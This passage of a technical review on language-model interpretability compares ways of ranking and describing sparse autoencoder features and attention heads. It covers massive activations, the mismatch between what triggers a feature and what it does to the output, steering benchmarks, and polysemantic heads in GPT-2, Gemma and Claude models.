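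The test somewhat favors the dot product, because removing a direction from a vector moves the vector by exactly the size of its projection onto that direction. But among Qwen3-8B tokens whose vectors had similar lengths, cosine did better for only 40% to 70% of features, so much of cosine's advantage comes from comparing tokens whose vectors have very different lengths.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

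Some tokens have residual stream vectors many times longer than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied the very large individual values that make these vectors long, and called them massive activations. On a short sentence, a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B produced about 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive. The largest was about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. The massive values always occurred in the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first period or line break.

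These values barely depend on the text. Setting the four values to zero lowered LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their averages made almost no difference. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the values being present, but not on their varying with the input. They also draw attention to the tokens that carry them, which makes those tokens attention sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the vectors of such tokens keep nearly the same length and direction across middle layers and different inputs.

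Outlier dimensions, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, are coordinates with large values on many tokens instead of a few. Sun and colleagues found ten in LLaMA2-7B, none of which carried massive activations. Training therefore seems to give some coordinates a special role that the architecture does not. Anthropic researchers reported related evidence in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, when they found that the values in a model's residual stream were far from normally distributed but became almost exactly normal after a random rotation.

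Massive activations can ruin a ranking by projection. Suppose the first token's vector has length 10,000 and a cosine of 0.03 with the chosen direction, which gives a projection of 300. If the other tokens' vectors have length 200, none of them can score above 200. Ranking texts by their maximum projection then compares only their first tokens, whose scores are nearly the same in every text. Ranking by the mean favors short texts, because the 300 adds 30 to the mean of a 10-token text but only 1 to that of a 300-token text. Cosine ignores vector length, so the first token scores only 0.03.

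### One dominant direction in feature rankings

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that these vectors also distort rankings of SAE features. In the middle layers of ten models, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. The researchers trained several SAEs per model from different random starting points and ranked the features by how much removing each one raised the loss. They checked how many of the top 50 had a match in another SAE, meaning a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, only 5.5% did, compared with 46.6% of all features, so most of the features that seemed important were products of the random starting point.

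An SAE can build one very long vector from several features in many ways. For example, features that write (500, 500) and (500, −500) add up to (1000, 0). Removing the first leaves (500, −500), so the second coordinate is −500 instead of 0. Each feature then seems important because it cancels the other's error in that coordinate. In GPT-2, removing only the parts of the top features that lay outside the dominant direction did 97.5% as much damage as removing the features completely.

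To correct this, the researchers subtracted each vector's projection onto the dominant direction, trained the SAE on what remained, and added the projection back afterwards. A simpler correction keeps the original SAE and leaves out of the ranking any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is at least 0.01. This excluded at most 4% of features. The table shows the share of the top 50 features that had a match in another SAE:

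| Model | Original ranking | Dominant direction removed before training | Aligned features left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73.0% | 77.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 99.5% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% |

Attribution had the same problem. When the researchers ranked Qwen-2.5-7B's features by gradient times activation, none of the top 50 had a match before they removed the dominant direction, and 94% did afterwards. The Gemma-2 models needed little correction, probably because the dominant direction accounted for less of their variance. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it accounted for 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top features had a match without correction.

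More reproducible features were not always easier to describe. In one of the study's tests, the AUROC for descriptions of the top features rose from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the advantage of cosine-scored SAEs may also come from limiting the influence of a few tokens with massive activations. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, which Naihin and Stambler used, about 0.8% of tokens have extremely long vectors. One direction accounts for 99.1% of the variance when these tokens are included, but only 2.5% when they are excluded. The features found only in the standard SAE activated on tokens whose vectors averaged 48 times the mean length. These tokens are probably not the whole explanation, because removing the dominant direction changed average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in each of eight other models.

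### Ranking texts by a residual direction

Researchers should check for extremely long vectors before ranking texts. Leaving out the first token is enough in some models but not in others. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A cutoff based on length is safer. At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same share of tokens.

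Researchers should also leave these tokens out of the average they subtract from activations. If 1% of tokens have a value of 10,000 in one coordinate and the rest have about 0, the average in that coordinate is about 100. Subtracting it gives every ordinary token a value of about −100 there, which can dominate that token's cosine similarity with other vectors.

For ordinary tokens, the ranking depends on whether one centers the vectors (subtracts the average) and whether one divides by length. Suppose the chosen direction is (0, 1) and the average vector over a large collection of texts is (8, 2):

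| Text | Vector | Projection | Cosine | Centered projection | Centered cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (30, 6) | **6** | 0.20 | **4** | 0.18 |
| Q | (8, 5) | 5 | 0.53 | 3 | **1** |
| R | (2, 4) | 4 | **0.89** | 2 | 0.32 |

Projection ranks P highest because its vector is long. Cosine ranks R highest because its vector lies almost entirely along the chosen direction, and centered cosine ranks Q highest because it differs from the average only along that direction. Centering doesn't change a ranking by projection unless each text's score is a sum over its tokens. In that case, centering subtracts 2 for every token, which lowers the scores of long texts most.

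If the direction comes from a neuron's weights, cosine without centering but with the learned scale g is the best choice because it matches what the neuron receives. For directions from labeled texts or SAEs, the evidence favors cosine in the middle and later layers of models with RMSNorm, but the dot product may do as well or better in early layers. Projection is still the right measure of how much the model's components have written along a direction in total.

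Centering the vectors before taking the cosine helps when they all share a large common part, but it can also give high scores to texts whose vectors barely differ from the average. For example, the vector (8, 2.01) differs from the average by only (0, 0.01), yet its centered cosine is 1, the same as Q's. Requiring a minimum length for the centered vector would exclude such cases.

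## Whether what triggers a component matches what it does to the output

Researchers usually describe a component by what the texts that trigger it most strongly have in common, but some describe it by what it makes the model say. The two descriptions can differ even when the trigger is obvious. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports an SAE feature that activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

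The difference matters most for steering, which means amplifying or suppressing a component to change what a model writes. Someone who chose this feature from the examples that activate it most would probably expect amplifying it to make "primary" dominate the text, not "school".

Most tests of whether a component's trigger matches its effect use SAE features, which already have a scalar activation. A feature's encoder vector determines what triggers it, and its decoder vector determines what it writes to the output. These vectors can differ, but a mismatch mainly affects how to describe the feature, because ranking texts by activation or by effect gives the same top examples unless later layers respond to the feature differently in different texts.

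### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues use one list of tokens to measure both what triggers a feature and what the feature does to the output. To make the list, they apply the logit lens to the feature's decoder vector and keep the 20 tokens it promotes most.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and pick the most active token in each. The score is the share of these tokens that are on the list:

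S_in = (top-activating tokens on the list) / (all top-activating tokens).

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without amplifying the feature. The amplification adds ten times the activation of the most active feature. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary, then

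P = (1 − r/|V|) p, and S_out = P(amplified) − P(original).

The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token, so the output score is roughly the rise in probability. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A later feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

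Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. The few features that scored high on both were hard to steer with. One had "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it made the model repeat "lenses".

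Part of this opposition follows from the definitions. A feature activates at the current token, while the output predicts the next one. A feature that promotes "hair" is most useful just before "hair", perhaps on "her" or "long", so "hair" is unlikely to be among its top-activating tokens. A feature that fired only on commas in contracts would also have an input score near zero, unless its decoder vector promoted commas. A low input score therefore means that the trigger tokens differ from the promoted tokens, and the feature may still have a clear trigger.

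### How much filtering improves steering

Arad and colleagues counted how many words from a feature's list the model wrote in each steered text. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, while discarding the same number of features at random did not help. This suggests that triggers are not a good guide to effects, since selecting by output score would add little if they were. The test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same list.

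AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, provides a more independent test. A language model rates each steered text for the concept, fluency and adherence to instructions, and the combined score ranges from 0 to 2. The table shows results for an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features without a filter, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
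| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain, but this compares the third row with the first. Their unfiltered features did better than those in the original benchmark, possibly because the sampled instructions differed or the judge was unstable. Compared with their unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Filtering still helped, but a plain request in the prompt worked about twice as well.

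### Describing a feature by its outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, asked how well descriptions in words capture each side. They gave a language model one of three kinds of evidence about a feature:

- **MaxAct**: texts that activate the feature strongly.
- **VocabProj**: the tokens that the feature's vector promotes and suppresses most, according to the logit lens.
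- **TokenChange**: the tokens whose logits change most, on average over 32 random prompts, when the researchers set the feature to a high value.

The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. Each sentence was scored by the feature's maximum activation over its tokens, and the description passed if the average score was higher for the first five. In the output test, the researchers generated one set of texts while amplifying the feature and two more sets while amplifying two random features, one for each. A judge then picked the set that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

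For SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, MaxAct descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for VocabProj and 54.9% for TokenChange. Top examples gave some information about a feature's effect, but less than VocabProj, which needs only a single matrix multiplication. MaxAct did better than the other two on the input test. The same pattern held across the models and feature types in the study.

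Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The improvement on the input test is more surprising. For the same Gemma features, MaxAct alone passed about 57% of the time, and adding TokenChange's tokens raised this to 67%. The extra tokens should not have helped if a feature's effect were unrelated to its trigger. Part of the gain may simply come from length, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions give the second model more chances to produce a word that activates the feature.

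They also used outputs to find triggers for "dead" features, for which a public database listed no activating text. They built prompts from the tokens that each feature promotes or suppresses and from descriptions based on those tokens. At least one prompt activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, one of these tokens after the start-of-text marker was enough. But they tried about 1,600 prompts per feature, so some successes may be luck.

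### Reading the effect from the weights

*Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes features without running the model on any text. Its opening example is a feature in layer 35 of Gemma-2-9B. A language model had described this feature, based on its top examples, as "scientific terminology and statistical data", but the feature's decoder vector promotes the word "among".

The two descriptions are compatible. Scientific writing often compares groups, as in "highest among older patients", so the feature may activate where "among" is a likely next word. But the label covers a wide range of text in which "among" would be out of place, and a reader could not guess the word from the label.

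To see how common such clear effects are, Liu and Deng list the tokens that each decoder vector promotes and apply three criteria. The top tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the logits must be concentrated on a few tokens. They set each threshold at the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B met all three criteria.

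The one-quarter figure depends heavily on these thresholds. At the layer used to set them, 12.5% of features would pass if the criteria were independent, and 50% would pass if the criteria always agreed. Across the layers of Gemma-2-9B, moving the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the average share of features that passed from 50.5% to 10.0%.

The pattern across layers was more stable. In Llama, almost no features in the first layers promoted a coherent set of words, while over 60% did in the last layer. In Gemma, the share was high in both early and late layers and low in the middle. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, so an early Gemma feature that represents the word "primary" will also seem to promote it. Llama uses separate matrices. When Liu and Deng compared Llama's encoder vectors with its embedding matrix, they found many coherent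 features in the first layers and hardly any after the first third.

This helps explain why early Gemma features can pass the weight test and still have output scores near zero. The logit lens shows which words a vector resembles, but later layers may do something else with it before the model makes its prediction.

Liu and Deng also checked the effects by ablation. They set each selected feature to zero on a text where it was most active and measured the change in the logit of its top promoted word. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.12 for features that had decoder vectors of similar length but no coherent words. The comparison favors the selected features, because each was tested where it was most active, while the comparison feature only had to be active on that text.

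At layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, the median was 1.36. A change of that size makes an unlikely word about four times as likely, for example raising its probability from 0.01% to 0.04%, so the output score can still be near zero.

Features without coherent words may still have an effect that such lists miss. In a second analysis, Liu and Deng treat two features i and j as if they were the vectors of two tokens and compute the score

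qᵢ·kⱼ / √m

for each attention head in the next layer. Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the query and key that the head would compute from the two decoder vectors, and m is their number of entries. In the Gemma models, features without coherent words tended to have somewhat higher scores than those with them, though the two groups overlapped a lot. Some features may therefore mainly influence where later heads attend.

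### An agent that links triggers and effects

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that describes what triggers a feature, what the feature does to the output, and how the two are related. The agent can revise each part of the description for up to ten rounds. By default, it amplifies the feature in texts that normally activate that feature, whereas Arad and colleagues used one neutral prompt for all features.

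The agent's three descriptions receive separate scores. For the trigger, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar prompts that should not. If A is the share of the first group that do activate it and B the share of the second group that don't, the score is

2AB / (A + B).

A description that is too broad might have A = 1 but B = 0.4, which gives 0.57. The effect score is the share of the total rise in logits that comes from words matching the description, minus a penalty for matching words whose logits fell. A language model rates the relation from 1 to 5.

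On 100 features, the agent's effect descriptions scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The agent receives its scores as feedback between rounds, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

Among 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B, 215 had reliable descriptions of both trigger and effect. Liu and colleagues sorted these by how the two were related. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had done something similar by hand for 100 features, comparing MaxAct descriptions with VocabProj descriptions. Their categories were not the same, but they can be roughly matched:

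| Relation between trigger and effect | Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 41% | 29.3% |
| Different but related | 46% | 63.7% |
| No clear relation | 13% | 7.0% |

In the middle row, one of Liu and colleagues' features responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight". One of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' features responds to text about business competition and promotes words about war, which fits phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In the last row, a feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

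Both studies suggest that a label based on triggers alone gets the effect wrong, or only partly right, for more than half of the features. They also suggest that trigger and effect are rarely unrelated, but this is less certain. Both studies considered only features with two reliable descriptions. The agent could also keep revising its account of the relation until the judge accepted it, and one can connect many pairs of concepts with a little ingenuity. One accepted relation links "alone" to "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Pairing the trigger of one feature with the effect of another would show how often the judge accepts a link between unrelated concepts.

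Human ratings give some support to the scores. Two researchers rated 40 of the agent's accounts without seeing its scores, and their ratings correlated with those scores at 0.81 and 0.78.

Liu and colleagues also used the descriptions to choose features for steering, on 500 concepts from AxBench at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured steering scores while keeping different shares of the features and compared the areas under the resulting curves. Their method did 30.5% better than filtering by output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that filtering by output score did about 6% worse than not filtering. The gain Arad and colleagues found in the 9-billion-parameter model therefore does not seem to carry over to every model and layer.

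### Interpretable features and steering

If triggers matched effects, SAEs whose features have clear triggers should also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature from examples and then predict which other texts would activate it. To measure steering, they used AxBench scores for 100 features per SAE. These features' concept labels came from such descriptions, so a low steering score can mean that a label fits the feature's trigger but not its effect.

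They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, this is

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active features per token (0.54). With about 520 active features it was slightly negative (−0.22), but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

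Wang and colleagues then proposed another rule for choosing features to steer with. They amplify one feature and measure the change in how concentrated the model's prediction is. If p₁ to pₖ are the k highest probabilities, they compute

C = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

with and without the amplification, and prefer features for which C changes most in either direction. They used k = 1. If the top probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, C falls by 1.39. The table gives average steering scores:

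| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that their rule improves on the output score by 52.52%, which is the difference in percentage points between the two rules' average gains over no selection. Relative to the output score, the improvements in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. The researchers also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so the final set does not depend on the rule alone.

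The rule doesn't depend on what triggers a feature or what the output means, so a feature that made the model repeat commas could have a large change in C. The rule still works, which suggests that many features are bad for steering because they hardly affect the output, rather than because they promote the wrong words.

Among the selected features, tau fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap between interpretability and steering widens for the most useful features. However, the steering score now covered only the selected features, while the interpretability score still described each SAE's features in general, so some weakening of the correlation was to be expected.

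### The reply that each description covers one half

Liu and Deng argue that activation-based methods capture only half of what there is to know about a feature. On this view, "scientific terminology" and "among" are compatible descriptions, because the first describes what the encoder vector reads and the second describes what the decoder vector writes.

Much of the evidence fits this reply. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, each kind of description did best on the tests of what it describes, and most of the pairs of descriptions in the table above differ without contradicting each other. But the reply justifies labels from top examples only as descriptions of triggers, not as predictions of what a feature will do. Such predictions are unreliable, with a pass rate of 49.2% on a test where guessing gives 33%.

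What triggers a feature and what it does to the output are also more closely related than the image of two halves suggests. Output tokens helped to find texts that activate features, and in both studies more than 85% of the features with two good descriptions had a recognizable link between those descriptions. The link is often between a word and what tends to come next, as with "primary" and "school".

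Some features may lack a clear trigger or a clear effect on the output. Features in the middle layers of Gemma scored low on both of Arad and colleagues' measures, and most features in Liu and Deng's study did not promote a coherent set of words. These features may have effects that are hard to put into words, such as changing where a later head attends.

A component's effect on the output may also vary too much for one description. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects differ between inputs and sometimes go against the intended direction. It proposes measuring whether a feature's effects across many inputs are similar, vary in a few regular ways, or are scattered. A feature with scattered effects could have a clear trigger but no general description of what it does to the output.

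Amplifying a feature far beyond its usual activation can also produce behavior, such as endless repetition, that the feature never causes in ordinary text. Ablating the feature on texts where it is naturally active avoids this problem, but measures its effect only on those texts.

### What carries over to heads and MLP blocks

The distinction between trigger and effect applies to any component. Head L10H7, which McDougall and colleagues studied, attends to an earlier word that the model is about to repeat and makes that word less likely. A list of the head's top examples by attention weight would show the repeated words but not that the head suppresses them.

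These methods are harder to apply to attention heads. An SAE feature always writes along the same decoder vector, so applying the logit lens once gives one list of words. A head writes a different vector depending on which tokens it attends to. Researchers can apply the logit lens to the head's output on each text, or use its OV circuit to work out which words it promotes for each attended token. The result is a rule such as "promote the attended word", which already combines trigger and effect. Researchers can also amplify a head, but the direction of the change would differ from text to text.

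The numbers may not hold for other components either. Arad and colleagues studied only residual stream features and note that features of attention and MLP layers might behave differently. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested MLP neurons and SAE features trained on MLP layers. Their pass rates on the output test were only 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for residual stream features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which makes its features harder to steer with. The same may be true of individual heads.

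For a whole MLP block, even the trigger is hard to describe, because texts that produce the same output norm may activate entirely different neurons. Averaging the block's outputs over its top examples before applying the logit lens could produce a list of words that fits none of those texts. Applying the logit lens to each text separately would show whether the block promotes similar words on all of them.

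## Whether one number can describe a component with several behaviors

A neuron always writes along the same direction, and its activation sets only how much it writes. An attention head can write in as many independent directions as it has dimensions, often 64 or 128, so it can do unrelated jobs and write each result in its own direction, where later components can read it separately. Luger and colleagues point out that a neuron cannot do this. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, later components need information from other neurons to tell which one occurred.

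A single score mixes a head's functions. Suppose a head writes (5, 0) when it reads a year and (0, 3) when it joins two halves of a long word. Norm ranks every year above every long word, so years alone could fill the list of top examples. Projection onto (0, 1) gives only the long words a score above zero. Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) gives years a score of 3 and long words 2.4, so a little variation in the outputs would produce a mixed list. Ablating the whole head has a similar limitation because, as Kadem and Zheng note, it disrupts all the head's functions at once, so it shows that the head matters but not which functions it matters for.

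Many attention heads seem to have several roles. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the ten SAE features that each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small contributes to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate is rough, because it relies on human judgment and ten features may be too few to reveal a general pattern. If it is right, heads with one main role, such as the copy-suppressing head L10H7, are exceptions.

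Kissane and colleagues checked the result for one head, 10.2, without using SAEs. The head's features suggested that it both copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completes the random-looking ends of web addresses. The team wrote test texts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 had the largest average effect on the loss in both tasks.

### How HeadVis combines several scores

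HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, uses different scores at different stages. A researcher first picks a head from a scatter plot of summary measures, such as the induction score. HeadVis then shows texts grouped by the head's maximum attention weight and colors each token by the largest weight it gives to any other token.

HeadVis looks for separate behaviors by taking the token pairs with the largest output norm and collecting the head's query, key and output vectors for each pair. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plots the vectors along these directions. Separate clusters suggest that the head has more than one behavior. Choosing pairs by norm excludes most attention sinks, but it would also exclude a behavior whose outputs always have small norms.

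Researchers can also split the attention score between two tokens into interactions between pairs of features, one at each token. Luger and colleagues used this on a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". The head works like an induction head but matches the sound at the end of the line instead of the token. The induction score only counts exact repeats, so it doesn't measure this behavior.

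### Three behaviors in one head

Earlier research had described another head in the same model as a "line width" head. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model work out how long the current line is. On general text, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviors:

- The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
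- The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head attends from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The three behaviors formed separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs, and accounted for most of the examples the researchers looked at. Testing the head only on line breaks would have missed two of the three. A ranking by maximum attention weight mixes all three, so the reader has to separate them.

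The top examples also failed to show exactly which years the head responds to. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits later years the same way. The attention patterns and feature interactions had not shown this limit either.

Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but they treat PCA as a way to find hypotheses, not test them. Two behaviors can look separate in a PCA plot even if the difference doesn't affect the attention score, or overlap there but be separate in dimensions the plot leaves out. A stronger test would be to build three heads with one behavior each and check whether together they reproduce the original head. The researchers also don't know whether other heads take part in these behaviors.

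### A head whose known use is missing from its top examples

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. A small group of heads attended to the correct option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Suppressing this feature on the correct option and adding it to another changed the model's answer. They caution that their labels describe what the heads do on this prompt, and they expect the heads to do other things on other prompts.

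When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads in HeadVis, none of its top examples was a multiple-choice question. They were not surprised, because such questions are a small share of the data. Attention weights also can't exceed 1, so many texts probably score close to the maximum, and the few that HeadVis displays are unlikely to include a rare use of the head. A head can therefore be important for a task that never appears in its top examples.

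PCA did not help either, because the vectors formed one continuous cloud. The feature interactions were more informative. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue, the head attended from a position where the model was about to produce some content to one where it had marked that content as relevant. The head then copied information from the second position to the first.

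The features differed in each case, so the head could have many behaviors with a similar form. But the head's key matrix maps several of these "relevant content" features close together, although they are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general behavior. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test.

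### A pattern that is clear only in constructed sentences

The last head attends from countries to cities in other countries. The tokens it attends from and to most strongly are mainly places, with some people and teams, but the relation between them was not clear from the top examples. In one example, the head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets.

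This suggested that the head might detect things that do not belong together. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as "all cities in" a country, although one is foreign. In 98% of them, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's weights turn the slight similarity between a country and its own cities in the residual stream (an average cosine of 0.17) into the negative similarity between queries and keys described earlier.

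The pattern was much harder to see on natural text. Some examples were not about places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied features related to Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a", which a reader could not have known from the tokens alone.

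Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. With the other 51 African countries, however, the median was only 0.27. Most of these countries received more attention than Zambia but far less than Ivory Coast, so something else must have contributed. Luger and colleagues believe they have found only part of what the head does with places.

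Even one attention weight can have several causes, so two texts could have the same weight for different reasons. Kamath and colleagues had a model complete a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends in "Aunt Mary". The attention to "Sue" came partly from a match between "Mary" and a feature for the token after "Mary", and partly from a match between features for the names of aunts and uncles.

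### Features of attention outputs

Researchers can avoid these problems by replacing the head's output vector with many separate activations. For MLP blocks, they often use transcoders, which reproduce a block's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Attention is harder to split up because its output also depends on other tokens.

Kissane and colleagues train one SAE for a whole attention layer. They join the result vectors r₁, r₂, … of all its heads into one long vector, and a feature's activation is

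f = max(0, w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + b),

where wₖ is the part of the feature's encoder vector that reads from head k and b is a constant. The score belongs to the layer, but each term shows how much one head contributed. To assign features to heads without running any text, the researchers also compare the lengths of the corresponding parts of the decoder vector. This is how they chose the ten features for each head.

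The features revealed a difference between two induction heads in GPT-2 Small. Those of head 5.1 mostly responded when at least two tokens in a row had occurred before. On random sequences, the induction score of head 5.1 rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the repeated part grew from one token to two or more. Head 5.5 scored about 0.7 with only one repeated token. The researchers then changed real texts with longer repeats so that only one token still matched. The average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Ranking the two heads by their induction scores on one kind of text would not have shown this difference.

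Top examples can mislead even when each feature has its own activation. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* trained a separate SAE on each head in GPT-2 small and looked for inputs that suppress a feature. A feature might promote "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", but not if the city is Montreal. More than a quarter of the features in the first layer had such exceptions. Top examples leave these exceptions out because they include only texts that activate the feature.

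### Thousands of smaller heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the attention layer with a much larger set of small heads, a method they call Low-Rank Sparse Attention. Each small head reads one number from each token and writes along one direction. Its activation at position i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (w·xⱼ),

where aᵢⱼ is the small head's own attention weight and w is the direction it reads. At each position, only the heads with the highest z are active. For Pythia-160M, they trained about 6,000 small heads per layer in place of the original 12 and let 64 be active at a time.

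Each term in the sum is one earlier token's contribution, so a researcher can see both where the head is active and where the information came from. He and colleagues compared automated descriptions of the small heads with descriptions of SAE features in 24 tests. The small heads did significantly better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15. Splitting attention this way therefore makes activations easier to trace, but it did not make the units easier to describe overall.

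The small heads are not fully independent. In Pythia, groups of 64 share their query and key matrices, because giving each head its own low-dimensional QK circuit reduced performance. Most of the small heads were inactive.

### Features that move between tokens

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, keep the original attention patterns and learn which information travels along them. In their multi-token transcoder, an encoder gives each feature an activation sⱼ at every source token. The feature then moves to other positions according to its own mixture of the original heads:

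tᵢ = Σⱼ (c₁a¹ᵢⱼ + c₂a²ᵢⱼ + …) sⱼ.

Here a¹ᵢⱼ is the attention weight of head 1, and the constants c₁, c₂, … are fixed for each feature. Each feature has two activation scores, s for where the model picks up information and t for where that information arrives. The top examples for s show what the feature reads, and those for t show where the model uses it.

The constants can be negative, so t can change sign. For example, one feature tracked a text's sentiment, and its activation changed from positive to negative when a negative statement was reversed. Ranking by the absolute value of t would mix the two cases.

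When Jermyn and colleagues limited each feature to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer equally well. The features also linked more tokens that seemed unrelated. This suggests that some behaviors are spread over several heads, in which case no score for a single head can fully capture them. The researchers present their results as preliminary.

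Other studies report behaviors that span heads. He and colleagues found that about 25% of their small heads correspond to several original ones. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model into about 10,000 active pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Removing one piece of the query matrix in one layer greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. That piece's interaction with one piece of the key matrix supported this attention in several heads.

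Luger and colleagues nevertheless write that they know of no confirmed example, in a real language model, of a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. Attention to recent tokens does not qualify, because it is visible in individual heads.

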